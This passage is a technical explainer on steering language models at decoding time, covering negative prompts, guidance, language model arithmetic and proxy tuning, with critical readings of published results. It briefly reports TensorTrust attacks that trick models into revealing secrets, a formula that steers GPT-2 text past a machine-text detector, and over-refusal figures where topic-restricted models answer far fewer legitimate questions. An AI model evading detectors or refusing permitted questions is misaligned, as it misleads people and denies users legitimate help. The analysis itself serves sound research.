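The negative prompt cancels out at γ = 1. Substituting γ = 1 + α gives (1 + α) log P(v | c) − α log P(v | n), which is the DExperts formula for an anti-expert alone. PREADD at α = −1, guidance at γ = 2 and the DExperts formula at α = 1 therefore all apply the same strength.

Sanchez and colleagues tried negative prompts on a small chatbot, GPT4All-J. They used its default system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the conversation, as the negative prompt. It ends by asking for "an appropriate response". The wanted prompt was the same text with one change, such as "a sad response". Because the two prompts share nearly every word, the subtraction isolates the sadness. At a guidance strength of γ = 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better than the unguided one 75% of the time, and it answered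 the user's question as well as before. From γ = 4, answers became less relevant to the question. The 611 votes were split across six strengths, roughly a hundred each, so the location of the peak is approximate.

High strengths reduced performance more on tasks with a right answer. On a set of 164 programming problems, a 350-million-parameter coding model solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because the model must run twice for every token.

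A later version shows the same trade-off on newer models. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the logits a model gives under the operator's system prompt and subtracts those it gives under "You are a helpful assistant" or under a prompt describing the unwanted behaviour. At α = 1, all five models tested followed precise formatting instructions more often than with no subtraction. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, followed 80% of them instead of 72%. At α = 2, all five did worse than at α = 1, and four did worse than with no subtraction.

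Dong and colleagues also told models to answer only questions on one subject, such as medicine. Llama-3.1-8B refused 18% of off-topic questions without subtracting helpfulness, 61% at α = 1 and 81% at α = 2. The share of legitimate questions it answered fell from 99% to 73% and then to 44%. They describe this share as stable, but it fell for every model in their own figures.

### Why subtraction overshoots

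Let p(a) be the probability that the text has an unwanted attribute a if a given token comes next. The early classifier methods already faced a choice between multiplying a token's probability by 1 − p(a), which is the exact way to ask for text without the attribute, and dividing it by p(a), which is what subtracting an anti-expert's logits amounts to. At a strength of 1, the gap between the two factors widens quickly as p(a) falls:

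| p(a) | Exact factor, 1 − p(a) | Inverse factor, 1/p(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |

The exact factor can't exceed 1, so once a token is almost certainly harmless, a further drop in its estimated harmfulness barely raises the token's probability. The inverse factor has no upper limit, so the token's probability keeps rising with each further drop.

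The inverse formula is popular partly because it needs less information. By Bayes' rule, the p(a) of a token v is

p(a | v) = p₀ × P⁻(v) / P(v)

where P⁻ is the anti-expert's probability and p₀ the chance of the attribute before anyone knows the next token. When the formula divides by p(a | v), p₀ is the same for every token and disappears in the rescaling. The exact formula has to know it:

P(v) × (1 − p(a | v)) = P(v) − p₀P⁻(v)

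Exact conditioning thus subtracts probabilities rather than logits, and so does DetoxiGen. At its usual strength of 5, DetoxiGen's formula matches exact conditioning for a text with a five-in-six chance of turning toxic, except that negative results are set to zero. That chance is far too high for most prompts, but the ceiling still applies, which may be one reason DetoxiGen's text stayed fluent.

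With p₀ = 0.3, the exact formula lowers "idiot" in the three-token example from 0.30 to 0.09 and raises "banana" only from 0.010 to 0.014. Squaring the exact factors to strengthen the suppression lowers "idiot" to 0.02 and raises "banana" to 0.016. Logit subtraction at α = 2 lowers "idiot" further, to 0.005, but raises "banana" to 0.11.

### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, worked out a correction for image generators. These programs begin with random noise and remove it in many small steps, and at each step a negative prompt pushes the picture away from the unwanted content with constant strength. Koulischer and colleagues started from the exact factor instead. Differentiating its logarithm gives

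∇ log(1 − p(a)) = −[p(a) / (1 − p(a))] ∇ log p(a)

The last part, ∇ log p(a), is the direction in which an ordinary negative prompt already pushes. The exact formula multiplies that push by p(a)/(1 − p(a)), which is 9 when the unwanted content is 90% likely, 1 when it is 50% likely, and about 0.01 when it is 1% likely.

The program has to estimate p(a) as it goes along. After each step, it compares the new picture with two predictions, one made with the negative prompt and one made without it. If the prediction made with the negative prompt is closer, the estimate rises, and otherwise it falls. This takes little extra computation, since the program makes both predictions anyway.

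Koulischer and colleagues first removed one class of object at a time from models trained on small labelled pictures, including CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes. At strengths high enough to eliminate nearly all the forbidden pictures, their dynamic method kept the quality and mix of the other classes closer to the original than constant guidance did, for all four classes they report. They also tried five prompts on a full-size image generator, Stable Diffusion. With "English breakfast" as the prompt and an egg as the negative prompt, both methods removed the egg. When the negative prompt was a skyline view instead, constant guidance still altered the picture, including a teacup, while the dynamic method left the picture almost unchanged. Five prompts is a small sample, and the researchers did not use a classifier to check that the unwanted objects were gone.

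Some language-model methods also vary the strength. *Accept or Repair* (2026) tests AdaCAD, which multiplies the strength at each step by a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If an unwanted prompt doesn't change the next-token probabilities, nothing is subtracted. But AdaCAD responds to any difference, whether or not the text is moving towards the attribute, and it applies the same strength to every candidate token within a step. It also sets no upper limit on the inverse factor.

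### The plausibility threshold

Most language-model methods deal with overshooting more bluntly, by barring unlikely tokens. Li and colleagues' rule keeps a token v only if

P(v) ≥ 0.1 × P(most likely token)

where P is the probability under the large model. In terms of logits, a token must score within 2.3 of the leader. DExperts' truncation serves the same purpose, but this cut-off adapts to the model's confidence: when one token dominates, few others survive, and when many are about equally likely, most of them do.

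Li and colleagues give an example of what the rule prevents. In the passage about Honolulu, the large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gives it 8 in a hundred trillion. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is about 37,000, the highest in the vocabulary. Without the rule, the output was gibberish, with a perplexity of about 200,000 instead of 18.

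In the three-token example, the most likely token is "person" at 0.69, so the cut-off is 0.069 and "banana", at 0.01, falls below it. At α = 2, the remaining probabilities are 0.995 for "person" and 0.005 for "idiot". "Idiot" is as rare as it was without the threshold, and the 11% that had gone to "banana" now goes to "person".

The threshold doesn't prevent overshooting among the tokens it keeps. For example, one harmless candidate might have a base probability of 0.60 and a p(a) of 0.01, and another 0.10 and 0.0001. Both pass the threshold. Dividing by p(a) multiplies the first by 100 and the second by 10,000, so the second ends up with 94% of the probability between them, even though both are harmless. Text generated this way can be grammatical but still drift towards odd word choices or a different subject.

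The cut-off can also protect the behaviour an operator wants to remove. If the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the cut-off of 0.095, so the insult's probability rises to 1, whatever the strength of the subtraction. Li and colleagues designed the rule this way to preserve easy predictions. For example, after "unic", both their models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, and subtraction alone would leave that token with a score near zero. The rule uses only the base model's probabilities, so it treats an abusive completion the same way as a safe one with equal probability.

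Thresholds also complicate the evidence for subtraction. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods meant to stop models that describe pictures from mentioning objects that are not there. These methods subtract the logits that the model gives when, for example, it is shown a distorted version of the picture. Adding a plausibility threshold improved the scores of all four, although it did not change what they subtracted. When subtraction with a threshold scores better than plain sampling, the threshold may therefore have produced some of the gain.

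To isolate the subtraction, Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of tokens, one naming an object in the picture and one naming an absent object. Let Δ be the logit a token gets with the clear picture minus its logit with the distorted one. Subtraction at strength α changes the gap between the two tokens by

α × (Δ for the right token − Δ for the wrong token)

A larger α helps if the difference in brackets is positive, but makes the error more likely if it is negative. Chen and colleagues found that some methods favoured the right token fairly consistently, while others made large corrections but also more mistakes. Increasing the strength improved some methods and degraded others. The same algebra applies to text, so strengthening a negative weight that fails to suppress something helps only if subtracting the anti-expert already makes it less likely.

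### The 2025 tests on system prompts

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance and the threshold together as a way to get chatbots to follow their system prompts when users ask for something else. Their negative prompt was the same conversation minus the system prompt, so the formula subtracts what the model would have written without its instructions. They set the threshold at 0.1, as Li and colleagues had.

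Their tests included 239 handwritten requests based on real system prompts, 504 conversations designed to draw the model into unrelated tasks, and attacks from TensorTrust, a game in which players try to trick a model into giving up a secret or granting access. They also moved precise formatting rules into the system prompt, and measured how often the model obeyed the rules of simple games and security tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases passed by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and by a version that Mu and colleagues trained further on examples of good behaviour and on pairs of better and worse answers. Guidance is set at γ = 1.5 (α = 0.5).

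| Test | Original | Original, guided | Retrained | Retrained, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distracting conversations | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Formatting rules | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Games and security rules | 62.3 | 61.8 or 63.5 | 85.3 | 84.7 or 85.9 |

The last row has two guided figures because Mu and colleagues tried a second negative prompt there, which omitted only the detailed rules. For the original model, only the gains on distracting conversations and formatting rules are well outside the margin of error. For the retrained model, none of the changes are well outside it. Retraining alone beat guidance alone on all five tests, and it adds no computation when the model runs.

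Mu and colleagues found that the threshold brought only modest gains, which is surprising because contrastive decoding fails badly without one. The low strength probably explains this. At α = 0.5, "banana" in the three-token example rises only from 1% to 2%, so a threshold has little to remove. They also suggest that guidance amplifies whatever mechanism the model already has for prioritising its system prompt. If so, a model that further training has already taught to obey has less to gain from guidance.

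## Formulas that add and subtract several attributes, from 2023

PREADD and classifier-free guidance each contrast two prompts. An operator who wants a story to be childlike, magical and only slightly formal has to combine more than two sets of probabilities. Dekoninck and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, proposed a general way to do this in 2023 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. They call it language model arithmetic. The operator writes a formula such as

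M_child − 0.6M_adult

where M_child is a model told "You are a child" and M_adult is the same model told "You are an adult". This is the formula behind the unicorn that pooped ice cream. The code they released, *language model arithmetic*, accepts such formulas almost exactly as written. The terms can be different prompts, classifiers or different models with a shared vocabulary. DExperts, PREADD and guidance are special cases of the notation, which also comes with a theory of what the weights mean.

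### A compromise between models

The theory measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

The divergence of P from Q is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero if every token has the same probability under both and positive otherwise. In the three-token example with "idiot", "person" and "banana", the base model's divergence from the toxic model is 0.59.

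Suppose the component models give probabilities Q₁ to Qₙ, and the operator assigns them weights λ₁ to λₙ. Dekoninck and colleagues choose the output probabilities P that minimise

λ₁D(P‖Q₁) + … + λₙD(P‖Qₙ)

P stays near components with positive weights, because distance from them raises the total, and moves away from components with negative weights, because distance from them lowers it. The formula M − 0.6M_toxic therefore favours probabilities close to the base model's and far from the toxic model's, with closeness to the base model counting for more.

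To solve the problem, let Λ be the sum of the weights. Expanding the logarithms and collecting terms turns the total into

Λ × D(P‖P*) + a constant

where

P* = softmax((λ₁ log Q₁ + … + λₙ log Qₙ) / Λ)

If Λ is positive, the total is smallest when the divergence is zero, so the answer is P = P*. To compute P*, the program adds the weighted log-probabilities, divides by the sum of the weights and applies softmax.

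The weights must sum to more than zero. If their sum, Λ, is negative, the same expression is smallest when P is as different from P* as possible, which puts all the probability on the token that P* makes least likely. If Λ is zero, as in M − M_toxic, the last formula divides by zero. The minimum puts all the probability on the token with the highest ratio of base to toxic probability, which is "banana" in the example.

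Some later methods use a similar optimisation without negative weights. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) blends two sets of probabilities for a model that answers from retrieved documents, and gives the documents more weight when the two sets disagree strongly. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) combines general preferences, such as staying close to the model and covering more alternatives, using weights that cannot be negative and must sum to one. These restrictions avoid the problem of a zero or negative sum, but they also prevent the method from subtracting an unwanted model.

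### Converting strengths

In M − λM_toxic the weights sum to 1 − λ. Dividing by that sum gives, apart from a constant that softmax ignores,

log P = log M − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (log M_toxic − log M)

This is the formula for an anti-expert without an expert, at a strength of α = λ/(1 − λ). The number in the formula is therefore not the strength at which the program subtracts the toxic model:

| Weight as written, λ | Sum of weights, 1 − λ | Strength, α |
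|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |

Going from 0.96 to 0.99 looks like a small adjustment but quadruples the strength.

In the appendix to their paper, Dekoninck and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights in their proof, and their table for GPT-2 models lists PREADD as M − 0.5M_toxic. Dividing that formula by the sum of its weights, 0.5, gives 2M − M_toxic. This is a strength of 1, which matches the α = −1 that Pei and colleagues used. In the main comparison, Dekoninck and colleagues ran PREADD with a weight of 0.6 on M_toxic, which converts to a strength of 1.5.

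Strengths from different papers can be compared only on the same scale. Pei and colleagues report that PREADD's text tends to degenerate once α exceeds 2.5 in size. On the scale used in language model arithmetic, that limit is about 0.71, so plain subtraction at a written weight of 0.96 would be almost ten times too strong. The DExperts formula needs no conversion, because its weights of 1, α and −α already sum to one. The formula in *Divergence Decoding* (2026), which applies the same arithmetic to make a model "unlearn" material, also needs no conversion.

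Dividing by the sum also weakens positive weights. M + M_formal gives each model half the total weight, so the result is a compromise between ordinary and formal text. A larger weight on M_formal brings the result closer to what the formal prompt would produce alone, but never beyond it. Going further requires subtraction. M_formal − 0.5M, for instance, becomes 2M_formal − M after the division. Dekoninck and colleagues give an example in which subtracting the unprompted model made an answer much more formal than the prompt alone did.

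### The union operator

Adding log-probabilities favours tokens that are fairly likely under every component. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.0001, an equal mixture scores it at about 0.0045 before rescaling. This makes it hard for one model to introduce unusual words. Dekoninck and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat-13b what a UFO is, aiming for an answer that sounded both human and alien. Prompting for both produced an answer that sounded only alien, while adding the two models produced one that sounded mostly human.

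Their union operator instead takes, for each token, the higher of the two models' probabilities:

union(Q₁, Q₂) = softmax(max(log Q₁, log Q₂))

The word in the example keeps its 0.2. The answer about UFOs came from an alien character trying to pass as a "fellow human". The operator fits the same theory, because the weights on the KL divergences may differ from token to token as long as their sum is the same for every token.

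Union is more useful for subtraction. Consider M − λ union(M_toxic, M). If the base model gives a token at least as much probability as the toxic model does, the union is just M, and the formula reduces to M − λM. Dividing by 1 − λ returns the base probability unchanged. If the toxic model gives the token more, the formula subtracts the toxic model as usual. Both cases fit into one line:

new P(v) ∝ P(v) × min(1, (P(v) / P⁻(v))^α)

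The factor never exceeds 1, so a token can gain probability only in the final rescaling, when the remaining tokens share what the others lost. In the three-token example at α = 24, the probability of "idiot" falls almost to zero, "person" rises to 0.986, and "banana" rises only from 0.010 to 0.014. Plain subtraction at that strength would produce "banana" almost every time.

Unlike self-debiasing, union compares the two probabilities by their ratio, so it also removes rare insults. At a strength of 24, a token that is twice as likely under the toxic prompt loses almost all its probability, and one that is only 10% more likely keeps a tenth of it. Harmless words that are slightly more likely under the toxic prompt are therefore suppressed too.

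The union operator also works poorly when the base model is almost certain to produce an insult. Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.95, the toxic model gives it 0.99, and the only alternative is one harmless word. The ratio for the insult is close to 1, so even at α = 24 its probability only falls to 0.88. Plain subtraction at α = 2 cuts it to 0.41, because it also multiplies the harmless word's probability by 25 before rescaling. Union avoids nonsense by leaving out these increases, but it then needs far higher strengths to suppress an insult that is very likely under the base model.

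*Detoxification for LLM* applies a similar restriction in a 2026 method that rewrites toxic text. The method adjusts a token only if a small toxic model scores it higher than the base model does and the difference is among the largest.

### Classifier terms

A formula can also contain a classifier C. It scores whole texts and does not supply next-token probabilities, so Dekoninck and colleagues first turn its scores into a distribution Q_C, in which each token's probability is proportional to the score of the text with that token added. The term λC then stands for

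λ × (D(P‖Q_C) − D(P‖U))

where U gives every token the same probability. Subtracting the second divergence leaves only the classifier's average log-score, so the output moves towards tokens that score well.

The two divergences in the classifier term have weights of λ and −λ, so the term adds nothing to the sum of the weights. A classifier can therefore have a negative weight of any size. Dekoninck and colleagues give the example M_gpt2 − 4C, where C detects text written by GPT-2. This formula pushes GPT-2 towards text that the detector classifies as human writing. The classifier's coefficient is still divided by the sum of the weights. In M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M), the weights sum to 0.04, so adding 0.04C gives the classifier a strength of 1, as in ordinary Bayes' rule.

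To save time, the program runs the classifier only on the most likely next tokens (50 in the example that comes with the code). It gives all other tokens the score of the text so far.

### The test on 4chan messages

For their main test, Dekoninck and colleagues took 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board that all scored above 0.5 on the Perspective API. They presented each message as the first turn of a conversation and had a model write a reply of about 32 tokens. M_toxic was the same model prompted with an extra opening sentence that described the conversation as threatening or sexually explicit, profane and full of negative stereotypes.

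They compared their formulas with self-debiasing, PREADD and FUDGE. FUDGE, a method from 2021, multiplies the model's probabilities by those of a classifier trained on unfinished text. The table gives average toxicity, with perplexity under the unsteered model in brackets. "Strength" means the strength of the subtraction after conversion.

| Method | Strength | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
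|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 0.288 (13.46) | 0.264 (22.90) | 0.269 (19.77) |
| Self-debiasing | own scale | 0.251 (15.52) | 0.230 (27.74) | 0.253 (22.52) |
| FUDGE | none | 0.234 (14.71) | 0.212 (24.36) | 0.241 (20.57) |
| PREADD, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.208 (12.73) | 0.183 (32.38) | 0.190 (23.07) |
| Union, 0.96 | 24 | 0.201 (11.08) | 0.170 (22.87) | 0.193 (19.67) |
| Union, 0.99 | 99 | 0.186 (12.05) | 0.171 (26.16) | 0.188 (24.15) |
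| Union, 0.96, with classifier | 24 | 0.172 (11.40) | 0.148 (23.93) | 0.174 (20.33) |
| Union, 0.99, with classifier | 99 | 0.162 (12.85) | 0.150 (28.01) | 0.174 (24.82) |

Union at 0.96 was barely less toxic than PREADD, and slightly more toxic on MPT-7b. Its advantage was clearer in perplexity, which stayed at or below the unsteered model's on all three models, while PREADD raised it by about 40% on Pythia-12b. Quadrupling union's strength from 24 to 99 helped noticeably only on Llama-2-13b. At 24, the formula has probably already removed most of the tokens it can, and the remaining toxicity comes from words that the toxic prompt makes little or no likelier. For example, a hostile message may already make an insult likely without any added prompt.

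Adding the classifier lowered toxicity on every model. But Dekoninck and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier on comments that Jigsaw had released, and Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, so the classifier may favour whatever Perspective scores well. Their other evaluation gives some support to this suspicion. They asked GPT-4 which of two replies was better, taking both toxicity and relevance into account:

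| GPT-4 preferred the formula / PREADD | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, 0.96 | 40% / 38% | 41% / 33% | 41% / 32% |
| Union, 0.96, with classifier | 43% / 35% | 41% / 32% | 42% / 34% |

GPT-4 had no preference in the remaining cases. On Llama-2-13b, the margin for union alone is small enough to be due to chance, but the classifier widened it. On the other two models, the classifier reduced measured toxicity by at least a tenth but barely changed the margin.

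The results also depend on how well the model can produce the unwanted behaviour when prompted to. On the smallest GPT-2, union at 0.9 lowered toxicity only from 0.30 to 0.28, slightly less than FUDGE did. On GPT-2 Large, union lowered toxicity from 0.29 to 0.21. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute this to small models not interpreting the toxic prompt well enough to serve as their own anti-expert.

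They also asked models to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, a task on which an anti-expert alone had failed in 2021. They combined subtraction with a positive prompt. On Llama-2-13b, the average positive score was 0.20 with no prompt, 0.26 with the positive prompt, 0.40 when they also subtracted a negative prompt as PREADD does, and 0.39 with union. GPT-4 still preferred union's continuations on all three models, by six to ten percentage points.

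### Fine-grained control

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether weights give finer control than prompts, using two formulas that each combined several attributes, such as happiness, simplicity, formality and sport. They changed one weight at a time and had Llama-2-13b-Chat answer 1,000 ordinary requests at each setting. For most attributes, the measured presence rose almost linearly with the attribute's share of the total weight. The highest perplexity was 6.2, compared with at most 4.8 for the individually prompted models. At the highest strengths of a classifier for educational content, the model occasionally wrote words that don't exist.

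Sport behaved differently. Its term was

λ union(M_helpful, M_sports) + (1 − λ)M_helpful

References to sport increased markedly only after the union's share of the total weight passed 1, and then became more frequent than with a prompt alone. The shares add up to 1, so one can exceed 1 only if another is negative. Here the plain helpful model had the negative share, and subtracting it removed the ordinary answers that had been diluting the sporting ones. When asked to describe the taste of chicken soup, the model compared it to a slam dunk, a fastball and a home run.

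Negative weights also changed the style of other answers to the same request. With a weight of −1 on the union of the helpful and formal models, the answer began "OH YEAH!" and called the soup a hug in a bowl. With −1 on simplicity, the model declined to answer, saying that describing a taste was "not within my capabilities as a machine". Its language was less simple, but the content had changed too. The simplicity prompt began "You are a helpful assistant", so the formula may have subtracted some helpfulness along with simplicity.

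Dekoninck and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of a weight can amplify the very behaviour that the formula was meant to suppress.

### The cost in model calls

Each language model in a formula normally has to run once for every token, so a formula with four of them needs four calls per token. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce this with speculative sampling, a technique first developed to speed up single models. It works because a transformer can check several existing tokens in one run, while writing them takes one run each. With M − 0.6M_adult, for example, the program does the following:

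1. It writes a few tokens using M alone.
2. It runs M_adult once on all of them and works out the full formula's probabilities.
3. It keeps each token with a probability of min(1, P_full / P_M), where P_full is the token's probability under the full formula and P_M its probability under M.
4. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the full formula makes likelier than M does, and discards everything after it.

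The text has exactly the same probabilities as if every model had run at every step. Language models inside a union can also be delayed this way, but classifiers still have to run for each token.

For a formula with four language models, this cut the number of calls per token from 4 to 1.44 and the time from 97 to 46 milliseconds, compared with 25 milliseconds for the model alone. Dekoninck and colleagues call the overhead marginal. That is fair for formulas with one added attribute, where calls fell from 2 to between 1.03 and 1.12, but the formula with four models still took nearly twice as long as one model.

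All the added weights in those timings were positive, and none was above 1. Larger weights move the result further from the base model, so the program rejects more of its proposals. The chance of keeping a proposed token is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of the smaller of that token's two probabilities. This chance is 70% in the three-token example with union at a strength of 24. In ordinary text, the two prompts would agree at most positions, so the program would keep more tokens.

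### Overlapping attributes

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Palette of Language Models* that adding and subtracting log-probabilities treats attributes as independent. For example, if an operator combines a model that writes formally with one that writes like a child, the output is less formal than intended because the second model also writes informally.

Separate effects sometimes add up. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) measured how two changes to a prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning and repeating the prompt, shifted the log-probabilities of responses. The shift from making both changes together had a correlation of 0.987 with the sum of the separate shifts. But those two changes are largely unrelated, while Yang and colleagues are concerned with attributes that overlap.

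Their alternative makes each attribute's coefficient depend on the token. They start from the law of total probability and try to minimise the information that two attribute models share once the output is known. After several approximations, an attribute with strength s and token probability p gets the coefficient

s × (1 + 1/p)

This grows without limit for rare tokens, so in practice they use s × (2 + e^(−p)). Its value is about 2.4s when the attribute model gives the token a probability near 1, and about 3s when the probability is near 0. They then add the base model's log-probability and divide by 1 + 2.37 times the sum of the strengths.

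The practical formula corrects for overlap less than one would expect from the argument for it. Each attribute's coefficient depends only on that attribute's own model, so a conflict with another attribute does not change it. The formula mainly gives every attribute two to three times as much weight relative to the base model as a linear formula with the same s would. It also penalises rare tokens more than common ones. With one attribute at s = 1, a token with a probability of 0.001 under both models loses nearly three-quarters of that probability before rescaling. This penalty would lower perplexity even if no attributes overlapped.

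On 2,000 toxic 4chan messages, the method lowered toxicity on Llama-2-7b to 0.159, compared with 0.199 for union at 0.96 and 0.270 for the unsteered model. It did slightly worse than union on Pythia-12b and MPT-7b. In this test, Yang and colleagues added three wanted prompts, for non-toxic, positive and fluent text, and subtracted nothing. The result shows that adding good attributes can compete with subtracting a bad one, but it gives little evidence about the new coefficient because they did not test a linear sum of the same three prompts.

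Their test of conflicting attributes is more relevant. They asked Llama-2-7b to continue film reviews under two prompts, one for a very positive tone and one for non-toxic text with a slightly negative tone. Averaged over ten ratios of strength, positive sentiment was 0.556 with their method, 0.533 with a linear sum and 0.442 with union. Perplexity was 6.6 with their method and 15.5 with the linear sum. The improvement in sentiment is small, and the penalty on rare tokens may account for much of the reduction in perplexity.

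Subtracting an unwanted tone to turn negative reviews positive had mixed results. Compared with the union formula, it raised sentiment on Llama-2-7b from 0.411 to 0.426, but also raised perplexity from 12.8 to 19.4. On Pythia-12b, sentiment fell slightly and perplexity improved. One drawback of the formula is that reversing the sign turns the extra penalty on rare tokens into an extra reward for tokens that are rare under the unwanted model. Plain subtraction already overshoots in this way.

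*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which involved some of the same researchers, deals with conflicts between attributes after generation. It combines attribute models by minimising weighted KL divergences, as Dekoninck and colleagues do, but allows no negative weights. Classifiers then score the draft, and a language model rewrites it in up to three stages to bring each attribute closer to its target while keeping the others steady.

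They also tested language model arithmetic on stories with several attributes. It was the most accurate of the nine methods that adjust output probabilities or internal states as the model writes. On one set of stories it matched the requested attributes 87.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a plain prompt. On another set it matched them 84.2% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the prompt. In a separate toxicity test it also did better, scoring 0.16 to the prompt's 0.29. But when they asked for strong joy and considerable fear in the same story, it missed the targets by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the prompt missed by 0.19 and C3TG by 0.08. Language model arithmetic also shifted attributes that were meant to stay the same by an average of 0.38, compared with 0.25 for the prompt.

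Many papers score each attribute separately and report the average, which would understate such conflicts. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) instead counts a text as a success only if it has both requested attributes. Systems did worse by that measure than on the study's other control tasks. One system achieved one attribute in 50.1% of its texts and the other in 24.9%. The average is 37.5%, but at most 24.9% of the texts can have had both.

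## Proxy tuning and logit offsets, from 2024

Language model arithmetic takes its attributes from prompts, classifiers and separate models, but much of what people expect from a chatbot, such as answering the question and refusing to join in abuse, comes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a large model is expensive and requires access to its parameters. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed a substitute called proxy tuning, which fine-tunes a small model, measures how its logits changed, and adds that change to the large model's logits as it generates text.

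### What the negative term cancels

Proxy tuning needs a small model in two versions, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. For every new token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the large model and both small models on the text so far.
2. It subtracts the untuned small model's logits from the tuned one's. The result is a logit offset, with one number for each token in the vocabulary.
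3. It adds the offset to the large model's logits, applies softmax and picks a token.

If z stands for the large model's logits, s⁺ for the tuned small model's and s⁻ for the untuned one's, the new probabilities are

softmax(z + (s⁺ − s⁻))

This is the DExperts formula at α = 1, and Liu and colleagues still call the untuned model an anti-expert. But s⁻ is now an ordinary language model rather than a model of bad text, so subtracting its logits from the tuned small model's leaves only the change that tuning made.

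Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had published the same formula a few months earlier as emulated fine-tuning. One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Next token | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Large, untuned | Result |
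|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Beijing | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Neither small model can identify the correct city. Tuning only makes the small model more likely to answer with a place, so the ratio raises the probability of both cities equally and lowers that of the year. The large model can identify the city but often answers with a date. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio gives the correct answer, which none of the three models gives reliably alone.

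Mitchell and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the subtraction. Fine-tuning on human feedback usually looks for a model that earns a high reward r without moving far from the original. The best compromise is

P_tuned(x) ∝ P_untuned(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its starting point. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) / β = log P_tuned(x) − log P_untuned(x) + a constant

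The difference between the two models' log-probabilities is therefore the reward, apart from its scale and a constant. Any fine-tuned model has such an implied reward, even if its developers never trained it with an explicit one. The equation holds for whole texts, but applying it token by token is an approximation.

Liu and colleagues point out that the same sum can be grouped differently:

s⁺ + (z − s⁻)

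Proxy tuning can also start from the small tuned model and add the difference between a large and a small untuned model, as in contrastive decoding. The output is identical, but this version makes it easier to see that proxy tuning improves on the small tuned model only if the large model has learned something relevant that the small one hasn't.

### Results with Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models, which come in untuned and chat versions at three sizes. Each model in the small pair had 7 billion parameters, and the largest model had 70 billion. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows the share of the gap that proxy tuning closed between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models.

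| Test | 7B chat | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
| School maths problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| Toxic outputs on ToxiGen (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

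They report that proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap on average. That average is well above the figure for maths and includes a test on which proxy tuning beat direct tuning. The untuned 70B model is also a weak starting point for the comparison, since it hardly responds to instructions. Anyone using proxy tuning already has the 7B chat model, and measured from that model's scores, proxy tuning closed 70% of the gap on open-ended instructions, 31% on maths and 27% on multiple-choice questions.

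ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group and measures how often it continues with more of the same. Proxy tuning cut the rate from 67.4% to zero, but the 7B chat model also scored zero on its own. One output from the steered 13B model is a refusal that begins "I cannot agree with or promote such harmful and discriminatory beliefs", so proxy tuning evidently transferred the small model's tendency to refuse. With DExperts, by contrast, the large model continued the text without the toxic words.

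On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model of the same size. Its answers were informative slightly less often (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters, which proxy tuning does not do, may damage some of its knowledge.

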